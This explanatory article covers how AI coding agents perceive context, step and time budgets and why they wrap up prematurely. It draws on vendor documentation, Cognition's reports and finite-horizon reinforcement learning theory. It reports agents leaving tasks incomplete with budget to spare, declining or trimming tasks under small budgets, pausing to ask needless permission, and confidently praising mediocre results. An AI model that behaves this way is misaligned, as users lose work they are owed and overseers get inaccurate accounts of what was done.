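# Budget awareness and rushing in AI agents that face context, step and time limits

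## The limits on an agent and how it learns what is left

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a command line or a web search, and reads their results until it ends the task or something stops it. The model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and the people who run it often cap its steps, running time or cost. Each of these limits is a budget. Developers mostly measure it in tokens, the fragments of text (a short word or part of a longer one) that a language model reads and writes.

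Budget awareness is behavior that depends on how much budget a model perceives it has left. It can be useful, as when an agent with a reliable warning of a cut-off saves its work and writes down what remains to be done. It can also be a failure, especially premature wrap-up, in which the agent ends or shrinks a task although enough budget remains to finish it properly. In both cases the behavior depends on the perceived budget, which can differ greatly from the real remainder. "Perceived budget" here means whatever remaining amount the model's behavior tracks, and the term makes no claim about feelings.

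### The agent loop and why its context fills

Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on them. In such an agent, the software around the model is called the harness. It runs the tools, manages the model's context and enforces limits. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* uses the example of fixing the failing tests in one file. The model calls a tool to run the test suite, and the harness runs the command and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then reads the two relevant files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. Its next reply is text with no tool call, which ends the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle at the core of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

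At every step the harness sends the model the conversation so far with the newest results at the end, so the prompt grows as the work goes on. The prompt and the model's output must together fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can hold at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, that maximum is one million tokens for most recent Claude models and 200,000 for the others. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tool definitions, messages and tool results all take up room. So does the model's reasoning. Most recent Claude models keep their reasoning from one exchange to the next, but for older ones it is removed by the API, the interface through which a developer's program calls the model. One large file or one command with long output can add thousands of tokens, and Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in answer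 to one message. Prompt caching lets a provider reuse its computation on repeated text, which lowers the price of that text but doesn't reduce the space it takes up.

The literature uses the word "turn" inconsistently. In Anthropic's guide to the agent loop, it means one round of tool calls and results. Bolin uses it for everything the agent does between one user message and its final reply, as does Anthropic's documentation of budgets. Using "step" for a single round and "request" for a single call to the model avoids this confusion.

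### What happens at each limit

The context window is the only limit that developers can't lift by changing a setting. If the input alone exceeds the window, Anthropic's API rejects the request with an error. If the input fits but the window fills up before the answer is complete, recent Claude models stop and give the context window as the stop reason. With earlier models, the API rejected such requests in advance.

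A good harness acts before either of these happens, usually through compaction. It replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary, and the same agent continues. Codex users once had to type a command to do this, but Codex now does it automatically when the token count passes a threshold. OpenAI's sample configuration for Codex sets a window of 128,000 tokens and a compaction limit of 64,000, so compaction happens when the window is half full. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in compaction, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request.

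Two other remedies are context resets and context editing. In a context reset, the harness clears the whole context and starts a fresh agent from a written handoff. Context editing removes only stale material, typically the results of old tool calls. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports Anthropic's test of context editing on a 100-turn web-search evaluation. Agents used 84% fewer tokens and completed workflows that would otherwise have failed because the context ran out. Anthropic was measuring its own product with its own test, but a reduction is not surprising, since a search agent collects a lot of text that it needs only once.

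The output cap is a separate limit that counts only the tokens a model generates in one request. When the model reaches it, the answer stops, even if it is unfinished. A developer sets the cap with the `max_tokens` parameter, which can go up to 128,000 on the Claude models with the million-token window. An agent can reach this cap while most of its context window is still free.

The harness enforces limits on steps and money. The software kit behind Claude Code has settings for the maximum number of steps that use tools and the maximum cost in dollars, both off by default. When a run hits either limit, the calling program gets an error result that identifies the limit and contains no final answer. In the test-repair example, a cap of two steps would have stopped the agent after it had read the files and before it edited anything. The developer can resume the session with a higher limit, so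 the work is not necessarily lost. The dollar cap also covers subagents, the helper agents that the main one starts for parts of a job. Once spending reaches the cap, an attempt to start another subagent fails with the message "Budget limit reached", and the harness stops any still running in the background.

Limits on wall-clock time are less prominent in the main vendors' documentation. One appears in a small third-party add-on for Claude Code, described in Nuko Nova Dynamics' *Budgets and caps*, which pauses the work after four hours, after 50 turns, or when the agent uses up any token budget the user has set. At any of these limits, a harness can also submit whatever the agent has produced so far. This makes sense where a half-finished code change can still earn a score or be useful.

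### Termination, truncation and the advisory budget

In reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and learns from a score, an attempt ends in termination when the task itself is over, such as when the model submits an answer, and in truncation when a limit stops it while the task could have gone on. How training should score a truncated attempt is a hard question and may matter a good deal for rushing. The result messages in Claude Code's software kit also separate these two kinds of ending, with one label for a run that the model finished normally and others for runs that hit the step limit or the dollar limit.

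The harness treats a reply without a tool call as the end of the work, so if an agent stops early because it believes a limit is near, the harness logs a normal finish. A developer who counts only truncated runs will miss these early stops, which may well be the more common problem when budgets are generous.

A developer also has to choose between a hard cap and an advisory budget. A hard cap stops the agent whatever it is doing, so an agent that hasn't been told about the cap may lose its work in the middle of an edit. An advisory budget is a number that the model receives but no software enforces, so it has an effect only if the model acts on it. If that number is wrong or too tight, it can make the agent wrap up prematurely when no real limit is near.

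### Where a perceived budget comes from

The simplest source is a countdown in the model's context. Either the model's provider or the author of the harness writes into the prompt how much is left and updates the number as the work goes on.

Without a figure for what is left, the model can only estimate it from the length of the session. Its estimate of what it has used will be rough, because a transcript doesn't include a token count. Its estimate of the total may be worse. Suppose a model assumes a window of 200,000 tokens, the size for some Claude models, but its window is actually one million. After using 150,000 tokens, it would estimate that 50,000 remain, when 850,000 do. Compaction causes the opposite error for budgets that cover the whole task. It shortens the visible session without restoring the money or time already spent, so the model overestimates what is left. The transcript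 is an even poorer guide to wall-clock time, because the same number of tokens can represent a minute or an hour spent waiting on a test suite. An agent with a command line can check the time, but somebody still has to tell it the deadline.

The last possibility is a habit from training. If a model's training runs tended to end at around a certain length, it might learn to finish its work at around that length without calculating what is left. From outside, this habit looks much like an estimate, since both depend on the session's length. However, putting the correct remaining budget in the context ought to correct an estimate but might not change a habit.

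In practice, agents learn how much of their budget is left from a mix of sources. A model that sees the remaining budget still needs instructions or training to know what to do as that budget shrinks.

### A running figure for the context window

Anthropic introduced a feature it calls context awareness with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The API automatically adds a tag to the system prompt of every request with the size of the context window, 200,000 tokens. After each tool call, it also adds a line, labeled as a system warning, with the number of tokens used and remaining. The documented example is "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". The usage count includes image tokens.

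The figure measures the room left in the window, not the work the agent may still do. If the harness compacts the session or clears old tool results, room comes back, and an agent with little space at one step may have plenty at the next. In that case, 10,000 tokens remaining may mean that a summary is coming soon, and the task can go on for hours after it. The line does not show whether the harness will free up space. If it will, a model that treats the number as the limit on its remaining work has a perceived budget that is much too small.

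In June 2026, Anthropic's *Context windows* also listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the models with context awareness, and its sample figures showed a window of one million tokens with 965,000 remaining. It stated that Anthropic had trained Claude to use this information by "persisting in the task until the very end", whereas a model without it would have to guess, like a contestant in a cooking show with no clock. By November 2026 the page no longer included the training claim or the comparison, and it stated that only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive the tags. Sonnet 4.5 is now deprecated on Anthropic's own platforms. Anthropic gives no reason for narrowing the list. It may have found that the figures did not help newer models, or it may have preferred that developers set a budget explicitly, which it now recommends.

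### A budget for the whole task

The explicit alternative is the task budget, which Anthropic's *Task budgets* defines as an allowance for all the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and text in the model's response to one user message. The developer sends a total with the request, and Anthropic's servers insert a marker into the conversation that shows how many tokens remain. The marker updates while the model generates text and as it takes in tool results, whereas the context-awareness line appears only after a tool call.

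A task budget is advisory. Its stated purpose is to let the model pace itself and finish in an orderly way, with a summary or progress report. Anthropic says that Claude sometimes exceeds the budget when interrupting an action would do more harm than finishing it. Only `max_tokens` stops the model. The two limits are independent, because `max_tokens` covers a single request and the task budget covers a whole loop of requests. A developer who wants both a target and a firm ceiling has to set both.

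The API returns an error for any total budget below 20,000 tokens. A budget above that minimum can still be too small for the task, and Anthropic has warned that the model may then decline the task or stop early. Anthropic advises running a sample of tasks with no budget, recording how many tokens each one uses, and starting with a budget at the 99th percentile, the amount that only one task in a hundred exceeds.

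Anthropic's documentation gives an example with a total of 100,000 tokens and one tool, a command line. The user asks for a security audit of a code repository.

In the first request, the model reasons about the job and asks to run a command that lists the software packages the repository depends on and checks them for known flaws. The reasoning and the tool call use 5,000 tokens, which leaves the countdown near 95,000 at the end of the request.

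The client, meaning the developer's own program, runs the command and gets 2,800 tokens of output. It then resends the whole conversation with this output attached, about 7,800 tokens in all. The server does not count the first 5,000 again. It subtracts 6,800 tokens, 2,800 for the new output and 4,000 for the model's reasoning and second command, which leaves 88,200.

The third request carries about 13,000 tokens, but only the last tool result, 1,200 tokens, is new. The model writes its report in 6,000 tokens and ends the task. The server subtracts these 7,200 tokens, which leaves the countdown near 81,000.

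The audit has therefore used 19,000 tokens of its budget. A client that added up the input and output of all three requests would get about 35,800, because it would count the early material again in each later request.

### How a client can make the countdown run too low

A task budget has an optional field, `remaining`, in which clients that do their own compaction can state how many tokens are left. When a client replaces old messages with a summary, the server can no longer count the tokens in those messages, and the countdown jumps back toward the full total unless the client accounts for them. In Anthropic's example, a client with a budget of 128,000 tokens has removed messages that account for 45,000, so it reports 83,000. The client should not subtract tokens for anything still in the messages it sends, including the summary, because the server counts those itself.

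Trouble starts when a client resends the full history and also lowers `remaining` after every request. That looks like careful bookkeeping, but it charges the same tokens twice, once in the client's subtraction and once in the server's count. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Task budgets* contained a direct warning about it: the countdown drops faster than it should, and Claude wraps up earlier than the budget allows. Anthropic did not put numbers on the error, but they follow from its counting rule. For the security audit they come out like this:

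| Request | New tokens | Correct countdown at the end | `remaining` as the client sends it | Countdown the model receives at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 6,800 | 88,200 | 95,000 | 83,200 |
| 3 | 7,200 | 81,000 | 88,200 | 69,200 |

In the second request, the client has already subtracted the 5,000 tokens used in the first, but the server finds those tokens in the history and subtracts them again. By the third request, 11,800 tokens have been subtracted twice. In general, if B is the total budget, S the tokens used in earlier requests and c the tokens used in the current one, the correct remainder is B − S − c, but the model receives B − 2S − c. The error is small in a short task like the audit but severe in a long one, where the countdown reaches zero when the agent has used only about half of its budget.

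The developer may have trouble noticing the problem. Only the model can see the countdown, according to the June edition, and the API's responses contain no field for it. The agent stops at half the expected length, but the developer's records look normal. Constantly changing `remaining` also spoils prompt caching, so a rise in cost might be the first clue. Anthropic currently advises changing `remaining` only when the client replaces the history, and otherwise leaving it out.

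A countdown can also be too low even when the client makes no mistake. A new user message is supposed to start a fresh budget, but Anthropic notes that for now the countdown still counts earlier exchanges as long as they stay in the context. It describes a common case in which an agent stops, perhaps because its budget ran out, and the user replies "Continue." The user means to grant a full new budget, but under this rule the model starts with that budget minus everything it has done so far.

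Either fault would also distort a study of rushing. An agent that wraps up at half its budget because its countdown reads zero is responding correctly to the countdown, and the error is in how the budget was counted.

### What other harnesses tell the model

OpenAI's Codex has several signals, each of which the user has to turn on. The best documented belongs to Goals, a feature that keeps the agent working on one objective across many turns. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* lists the budget as one of the conditions that can stop the work. An agent that reaches its budget should stop substantive work, summarize its progress and any blockers, and name the next useful step. OpenAI adds that reaching a budget limit "is not the same as completing the objective". The model may mark a Goal complete when the evidence supports that, but only the user or the system can mark it as limited by budget.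 The records therefore distinguish a budget stop from a finished task, but only when the budget has actually run out. An agent that stops early can still mark the Goal complete if the check against the evidence is lax.

The signal reaches the model as text. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026) that the feature seems to rest mainly on two prompts that Codex injects at the end of a turn, one to continue and one for the budget limit. Daniel Vaughan, who writes a blog about Codex, reports in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (2026) that the first prompt lists the elapsed time, the tokens used, the total budget and the tokens remaining. An agent in this mode therefore receives the elapsed time, which neither of Anthropic's two mechanisms supplies.

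Codex also has an optional token budget for a whole session, including any agents working in parallel threads. *Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how the harness warns the model when the remaining tokens fall past set thresholds, by default at every tenth of the budget. Tokens are weighted, and in the example configuration text that the model reads counts at a tenth of the rate of text that it writes, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens uses up only 10,000. The remaining budget is therefore closer to an amount of money than an amount of text, and an agent that estimated it from the length of the session would get a quite different figure. Unlike a task budget, this one is enforced, though with some slack. *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that threads finish the response they are writing before they stop, and that the stop then follows the same code path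 as an interruption by the user.

An experimental mode, off by default, comes closer to context awareness. It gives the model an explicit figure for what remains (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.153.0*). All of these details about session budgets and the experimental mode come from Vaughan, an outside observer, and the software changes from month to month. His posts also differ on whether the reminders come at fixed intervals or at chosen thresholds.

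Whether an agent has a figure for its remaining budget depends on the model, the harness and the settings. A Claude model newer than Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receives no countdown from Anthropic's API unless the developer sets a task budget. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 do not support task budgets, and Claude Code does not support them with any model. An agent without a countdown can estimate what is left only from the length of its session and its training, unless the harness or the user writes a number into the prompt.

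## Reports from developers who run agents

Developers often use the term "context anxiety" when an agent wraps up work prematurely near a perceived context limit. The term refers only to behavior. It appears in Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, published on September 29, 2025, the day Anthropic released that model. Cognition sells Devin, an agent that takes on whole software tasks and may work on one for hours. The company rebuilt Devin instead of just swapping in the new model, partly because of how Sonnet 4.5 behaved as its context window filled up.

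### Shortcuts with room to spare

Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 adjusted its behavior to its own context window, which Cognition had not seen an earlier model do. Near the end of the window, the model summarized its progress unprompted and became quicker to settle on a fix and wrap up the task. An agent that is running out of context should do roughly that. But the model also took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete when plenty of context remained.

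The model also wrote many notes in files with names like SUMMARY.md, and it wrote more of them near the limit. It used more tokens on summaries when the context window was shorter, and sometimes more on summaries than on solving the problem. Cognition was interested in letting these notes replace part of its own memory system. When it relied on them alone, performance fell, and the agent lacked specific knowledge it needed. Some notes paraphrased the task and left out important details. Rushing can therefore hurt performance even if the agent never stops early, because the agent may use up its remaining context on notes that aren't good enough to work from.

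Sonnet 4.5 also ran many commands and read many files in parallel early in the session, then became more cautious as the limit approached. The parallel work filled the context window faster, so the rushing began sooner. Cognition guessed that the model had learned in training how much text its tool calls would produce, but had no direct evidence about the training.

Cognition first tried forceful instructions not to wrap up. An instruction at the start of the conversation was not enough, so Cognition had to add a reminder at the end of the prompt. It doesn't explain why the position mattered. The early instruction may have lost influence as the session grew, which would fit a general decline in performance over long contexts as well as budget awareness.

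Cognition found that changing the model's perceived budget worked well. It turned on Anthropic's beta version of Sonnet 4.5 with a one-million-token window but capped usage at 200,000 tokens, and the model then behaved normally, without the shortcuts. When a session has used 180,000 tokens, 20,000 remain in the ordinary window and 820,000 appear to remain in the larger one, although the harness will step in at 200,000 either way. The context holds the same amount of text in both cases, so if only the window size changed, the length of the session cannot by itself explain the rushing.

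This is the most informative observation in the post, but it is anecdotal. Cognition gives no count of rushed sessions before or after the change and describes no side-by-side test, and the beta may have differed from the standard service in other ways. With this trick, the model also gets no warning of the real cap, so the harness has to compact the session or save the work in time. The trick probably no longer works on Sonnet 4.5, for which Anthropic now lists a window of only 200,000 tokens.

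Cognition was also announcing a product. It reports that the new Devin was twice as fast and 12% better on its internal evaluations, but those gains reflect both a new model and all the changes to the agent, so they don't isolate the effect of the fixes for rushing.

### Precise but wrong estimates

Cognition observed that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that its wrong estimates were very precise. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's API, which is supposed to give the model a countdown of its remaining tokens. A model that repeated the latest figure should have been about right.

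The delay between updates can't be the cause, because a model relying on the latest update would overestimate its remaining tokens, not underestimate them. If the update shows 60,000 tokens remaining and the model then writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, only 55,000 remain.

Removing material from the context window could cause an underestimate, but only intermittently, and Cognition describes a consistent one. The harness may clear old tool results, or the API may drop the model's earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives, as it does for Sonnet 4.5. Either change frees space, but the latest line in the context shows the old, lower figure for remaining space until the next tool call.

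Another possible explanation is that the API kept reporting a 200,000-token window after Cognition enabled the larger one, which would produce a huge underestimate. But the model would then have received the same countdown as before, making it hard to explain why the trick worked. Cognition does not report what the countdown showed while the trick was in use.

It is also possible that Cognition's sessions contained no countdown. The post doesn't mention Anthropic's tags, and it appeared on release day, so the testing must have started earlier, perhaps before the tags were in place. A model without a countdown has to come up with a number itself, and it can write "23,400 tokens left" as easily as "not much left", so a precise figure isn't evidence that it measured anything.

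The cause of the errors is unknown. Cognition does not state how large they were, or whether it found the estimates in the model's reasoning, its notes or its answers to direct questions. A log pairing each estimate with the last tag the model had received would settle most of these questions. The choice of fix depends on the cause. If the model underestimated its remaining budget even after receiving a correct figure, supplying correct figures is not enough to correct its estimates.

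### Prompts against early stopping

Anthropic acknowledged the behavior soon afterwards, telling developers in October 2025 that Sonnet 4.5 might try to wrap up its work as it approached the context limit. It supplied a prompt for harnesses that compact the context or let the agent save its work to files. In the prompt, Anthropic first explains that the harness will compact the context window automatically, so the agent can keep working indefinitely. It then instructs the model not to stop early over its token budget, to save its progress and state to memory as the limit approaches, and to complete tasks fully.

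The prompt supplies information that the countdown leaves out, but it helps only if that information is true. It ends with an instruction never to stop a task early, regardless of how much context remains. In a harness without compaction, an agent that followed this instruction would run out of context in the middle of its work. The same guide has a more cautious prompt for very long tasks. It encourages the model to use its whole context but warns it not to run out while it has significant uncommitted work (changes not yet saved in version control).

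In November 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still contained the compaction prompt word for word. Anthropic gives no figures for how well it works. Cognition's experience suggests that a single instruction at the start of a long session may not be enough.

### Context resets and Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's engineers also changed the harness. In a 2026 post on building complete applications without human intervention, Anthropic describes an earlier harness it used with Sonnet 4.5. One agent split a product specification into a list of tasks, and a coding agent implemented them one feature at a time. Between sessions, the harness reset the context, with a handoff covering the state of the work and the next steps.

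Compaction alone had not been enough for Sonnet 4.5, and the resets became essential. Anthropic says compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate, so context anxiety can persist. This is puzzling if the model was only following its countdown, because compaction frees up room and the countdown's next update would show it. Perhaps the summary still made the session look long. Or perhaps compaction came too late, and the agent rushed each time it neared the threshold. A harness that starts afresh after each feature may keep most sessions away from the limit. Anthropic's description fits either explanation.

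Each reset adds tokens and delay. Resets also make the harness more complicated and leave the next agent entirely dependent on the quality of the handoff.

With Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, the behavior largely disappeared. The engineer dropped the resets and ran the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. But the harness had changed too. A planner now expanded a short request into a full specification, and an evaluator tested the running application as a user would. If the work fell below the threshold on any criterion, the evaluator failed it and sent back detailed feedback. An agent that stopped early would often have had to continue, so the evaluator could have hidden some remaining rushing. The engineer later removed parts of the harness one at a time to see what each contributed, but had already dropped the resets by then.

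The same post describes two causes of underdeveloped work that are unrelated to a budget. Agents confidently praised their own mediocre results, which could lead them to stop too soon. Without the planner, the coding agent also started building before specifying the work and produced an application with fewer features. In both cases, a developer might see a small, early result and blame the context limit.

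Two further posts from Anthropic, *Scaling Managed Agents* and *Agent Harness Design* (2026), describe the behavior as "gone" in Opus 4.5, a stronger claim than "largely removed", and the resets as no longer useful. The posts are not independent confirmation, because Anthropic's Lance Martin wrote one and co-wrote the other, and both seem to draw on the same earlier work. *Scaling Managed Agents* adds that Anthropic ran the same harness on Opus 4.5, which would be a cleaner comparison than one with a redesigned harness.

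The two models differ in more than their tendency to rush, even with an identical harness. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% on BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find information on the web, whatever compaction budget it received. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models benefited more from compaction, and an agent that writes better summaries needs resets less, whether or not it rushes.

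### Which models receive a countdown

A simpler difference between the two models may be that Sonnet 4.5 receives a countdown from the API and Opus 4.5 may not. Anthropic's lists of models with context awareness have changed over time and are inconsistent with one another.

In October 2025, Anthropic's prompting guide named only Sonnet 4.5. A year later, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* listed Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it still did on November 24, 2026. On November 25, Anthropic's context-window page listed only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

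These last two lists date from almost the same time but contradict each other about Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. At least one must be wrong, so they don't show that Anthropic withdrew the tags from newer models between October and November. Sonnet 4.6 was on both pages at some point in 2026, so it probably received the tags for a while. For Sonnet 5, the only evidence is the prompting guide. Anthropic does not explain the discrepancy, and neither page supports a guess about its motives.

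None of the lists from October 2025, October 2026 or November 2026 includes an Opus model. In early 2026, a third-party programming library documented on Docs.rs also listed only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as context-aware, although its settings covered Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 never had the tags, Anthropic's comparison changed the model and removed the countdown at the same time. The rushing might have stopped because the newer model handled limits better, or because it no longer received the countdown. Anthropic doesn't raise this possibility in its posts.

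### Budgets too small to start on

Models newer than Opus 4.5 still react when they are given a budget figure. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that a task budget that is far too small can cause "refusal-like behavior", for example when a coding task that would take an agent several hours gets the minimum budget of 20,000 tokens. The model may decline the task, stop early or drastically cut the task's scope. The API accepts such a budget without an error message. Anthropic advised developers who see unexpected refusals or early stops after setting a budget to raise it before they investigate other settings.

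This differs from premature wrap-up because the budget really is too small. Declining at once could be the best choice if the limit were firm, since the agent would otherwise use 20,000 tokens on something unusable, but a task budget is only advisory.

At the time, task budgets worked with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. So even if context anxiety had vanished in Opus 4.5, budgets still affected later Claude models. The warning doesn't include rates or specify how far below the required amount a budget must be before the model declines.

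### Claude Fable 5 and the visible count

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, can run for days on a single goal. But Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes rare cases in very long sessions where the model becomes concerned about its context budget and suggests a new session, offers to summarize and hand off, or trims its own work. This happens most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic recommends not showing such counts where possible. A harness that has to show them can also tell the model that ample context remains and that it should carry on.

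The link to the countdown suggests that the displayed number itself can trigger the behavior. Anthropic, which reported the link, has the best view of how the model behaves across many users, but it gives no numbers for "rare" or "most often". The link is also only a correlation. Developers who display a countdown may also run the longest sessions, so session length might explain some of the effect.

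An agent that can't see the count can't choose a good moment to save its work, so the advice to hide it suits harnesses that compact or save automatically. The reassurance that there is ample room is a fixed sentence, so it becomes false as the session fills up if the harness doesn't free up space. The context then contains both a low count and a promise of ample room.

A task budget also shows Fable 5 a countdown. This is compatible with the advice to hide counts, because developers who set a task budget want the model to economize. But they may also get some of the trimming and handing off that Anthropic tells others to avoid.

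Anthropic separately describes early stops that it doesn't connect with context limits and that have a different remedy. Deep into a long session, Fable 5 sometimes announces its next step without making the tool call, or asks permission for something it already has enough information to do. The user can reply "continue", or the developer can add a reminder that nobody is watching and that the model should carry out any step it has just announced. The harness logs both kinds of stop as normal finishes, so a developer who counts early endings will mix sessions in which the model reacted to a budget with sessions in which it only paused.

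By July 2026, Cognition was describing much longer runs. In Anthropic's promotional interview *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's Silas Alberti recalls telling an agent on Fable 5 to keep working until he woke up, and finding that it had made real progress for eight hours. The interview does not mention context anxiety, and his request was an instruction not to stop. Alberti also says that before Fable 5 an agent could stay on task for perhaps an hour at most. That is hard to reconcile with Cognition's statement ten months earlier, which praised Sonnet 4.5 for making sessions of several hours much more reliable. Both statements accompanied the launch or promotion of a product.

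Alberti gives another reason why earlier models stopped too soon. When they investigated faults in running software, they settled on the first plausible cause. He attributes this to training that rewarded them for giving an answer no matter what. A model with that habit would stop early under any budget.

### Later Claude models and other vendors

Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* has no entry on context budgets. It describes the model as finishing whole tasks without leaving placeholders and reasoning consistently throughout a million-token window.

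Anthropic's guide for Fable 5.1, a model released in September, doesn't list context budgets among its topics either. But its prompt for agents that work unattended is longer than the Fable 5 version, and the additions include an instruction not to stop because the context or session is long. Anthropic reports that much of the prompt's effect comes from the opening statement that the user isn't watching, so most of these early stops may have little to do with length. Anthropic also expects prompts for Fable 5 to work on Fable 5.1, and the advice about hiding counts could still be useful there.

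In November 2026, the overview in Anthropic's general prompting guide still covered unfinished work. It listed "finishing long tasks" among the differences for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 and, for Haiku 5.5, early stopping in long agent prompts. It gave no cause for any of these.

All the cases so far involve Claude and come from two companies that do business with each other. They can't show whether agents built on models from OpenAI or Google, or on open-weight models, rush in the same way. OpenAI advises developers using GPT-5.5 to define success criteria and stopping rules, especially for long work with many tool calls. That advice could prevent an agent from stopping too soon or going on too long, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 does either. Claude may also be overrepresented simply because Anthropic gave some of its models a countdown and then wrote about the results.

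### Agents that overspend

Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by using far more time or text than a task needs. Anthropic's 2026 post on using a team of parallel Claudes to build a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor) describes agents that had no sense of time and, left alone, would spend hours running tests instead of making progress on the compiler. The remedy was a fast option in the test program that runs only a small random sample of the tests.

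A token countdown would have done little to prevent this, since hours of testing may add very little text to the context. The same agent could in principle rush because its context window seems nearly full and also waste an afternoon because nothing in its context shows the time.

Newer models waste tokens in other ways. Opus 5 checks its own work unprompted, and Anthropic found that prompts asking for a final verification step made it check too much. Anthropic recommends deleting these prompts, which saves tokens with no loss of quality. Many developers presumably wrote them because earlier models skipped checks. A remedy for rushing in one model can therefore become wasteful in a later one, as the context resets did with Opus 4.5.

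When Fable 5.1 writes a long document at its two highest effort settings, which control how much the model reasons, it may draft much of the document in its reasoning and then write it all out again as the reply. The developer pays for the text twice, and the reply may hit the output cap before it is complete. Anthropic suggests a prompt that tells the model approximately how many tokens are available, that reasoning and reply both count toward that limit, and that a reply that runs over will reach the user cut off. Unlike the countdown that Anthropic advises developers to hide from Fable 5, this number describes a limit that will end the work, and the harness cannot extend it by compacting the session.

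## Theory: what an agent gains by knowing when it will be stopped

Whether an agent should finish early depends on how much it could still gain by continuing and how likely a limit is to stop it first. The standard reinforcement learning model for this choice is the finite-horizon decision problem, in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible in a fixed number of steps.

### Why the best action changes near the end

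At each step, an agent that knows when it will be stopped can choose the action that is best for the number of steps it has left. *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, points out that the agent's policy (the rule that assigns an action to each situation) may therefore change as the end comes closer.

The calculation runs backward from the end. Let V(x, h) be the most reward that an agent can expect from state x with h steps left. Then:

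V(x, 0) = g(x)

V(x, h) = max over actions a of [ r(x, a) + Σ P(x′ | x, a) · V(x′, h − 1) ]

Here r(x, a) is the immediate reward for action a, P(x′ | x, a) is the probability that the action leads to state x′, and the sum is over all possible next states. The first line is the end condition, where g(x) is the score for the state the work is in when the steps run out. From it one can calculate the values with one step left, then two, and so on back to the start. *Asymptotics of Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks* (2019) gives a version of this recursion in which later rewards also count for less.

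Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car stuck in a slow queue. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching an exit and nothing otherwise. At each step it can stay in the queue, with a 50% chance of moving up one place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up one place and a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. Suppose the exit is one place away and the other 10% of overtaking attempts leave the car where it was.

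With one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.80 and staying in the queue with probability 0.50, so the agent should overtake. With two steps left, it should take the safe action first, staying in the queue and overtaking only if that fails. This succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 for overtaking at once.

The reward is the same in both cases, so if an agent starts taking more risks or skipping checks near a limit, that isn't evidence that its goal has changed.

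The effect should also be confined to the end of the task. When the rules and rewards of a problem stay constant, the best policy stays the same for a long phase and changes with time only in the final phase, as *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026) explains for a problem in physics. An agent with an accurate view of a long task should work normally through most of it.

Exploration follows the same pattern. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a gambler with a fixed number of pulls on several machines whose payout rates are unknown. The more pulls remain, the more the gambler gains from trying an unfamiliar machine, because there is time to use what the trial reveals. With one pull left, the gambler should choose the machine that looks best. Cognition observed that Sonnet 4.5 was quicker to settle on a fix near the end of its context window, as one would expect from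 an agent whose perceived horizon is short.

For language-model agents, the limit is often on tokens or money, and a single action can use up a lot of it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) adds the remaining budget b to the state and subtracts each action's cost from it. The recursion is the same except that V(x′, b − cost) replaces V(x′, h − 1). *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) uses a value of this kind to compare one more search with answering immediately.

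The recursion should use the budget left until the work ends. If the harness compacts the session, that budget differs from the room left in the context window.

### Agents that can't tell how much time is left

If an agent's input doesn't include the time left, two situations that require different actions can look identical. Pardo and colleagues call this state-aliasing. Their simplest example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or jump to the second and earn 1. Once in the second state, it can't go back, and it loses 1 on every further step.

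With ten steps, the best plan is to stay for nine and jump on the last, which earns 1. Jumping on the first step earns 1 and then loses 9. An agent that can't tell the first step from the tenth does best by never jumping, which earns 0. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the general point that the best policy that ignores time can earn much less than the best one that uses it.

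The remedy is to include the remaining time in the agent's input. Time then becomes part of the state, so one fixed policy can cover every stage of the task. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) also describes making time part of the state. For a language model, a countdown in the context provides the remaining time as text.

Pardo and colleagues tested the remedy on 19 simulated control tasks, with agents trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. Some agents were given the remaining time as an extra input, and on several tasks they scored higher and learned more stably. The difference was largest when future rewards counted as much as immediate ones, where agents without the input often got drastically worse during training. In the full version of the car problem, with the exit nine places away, the agent with the input learned to adjust its risk to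 both the distance and the time left. Agents without it settled on various fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves.

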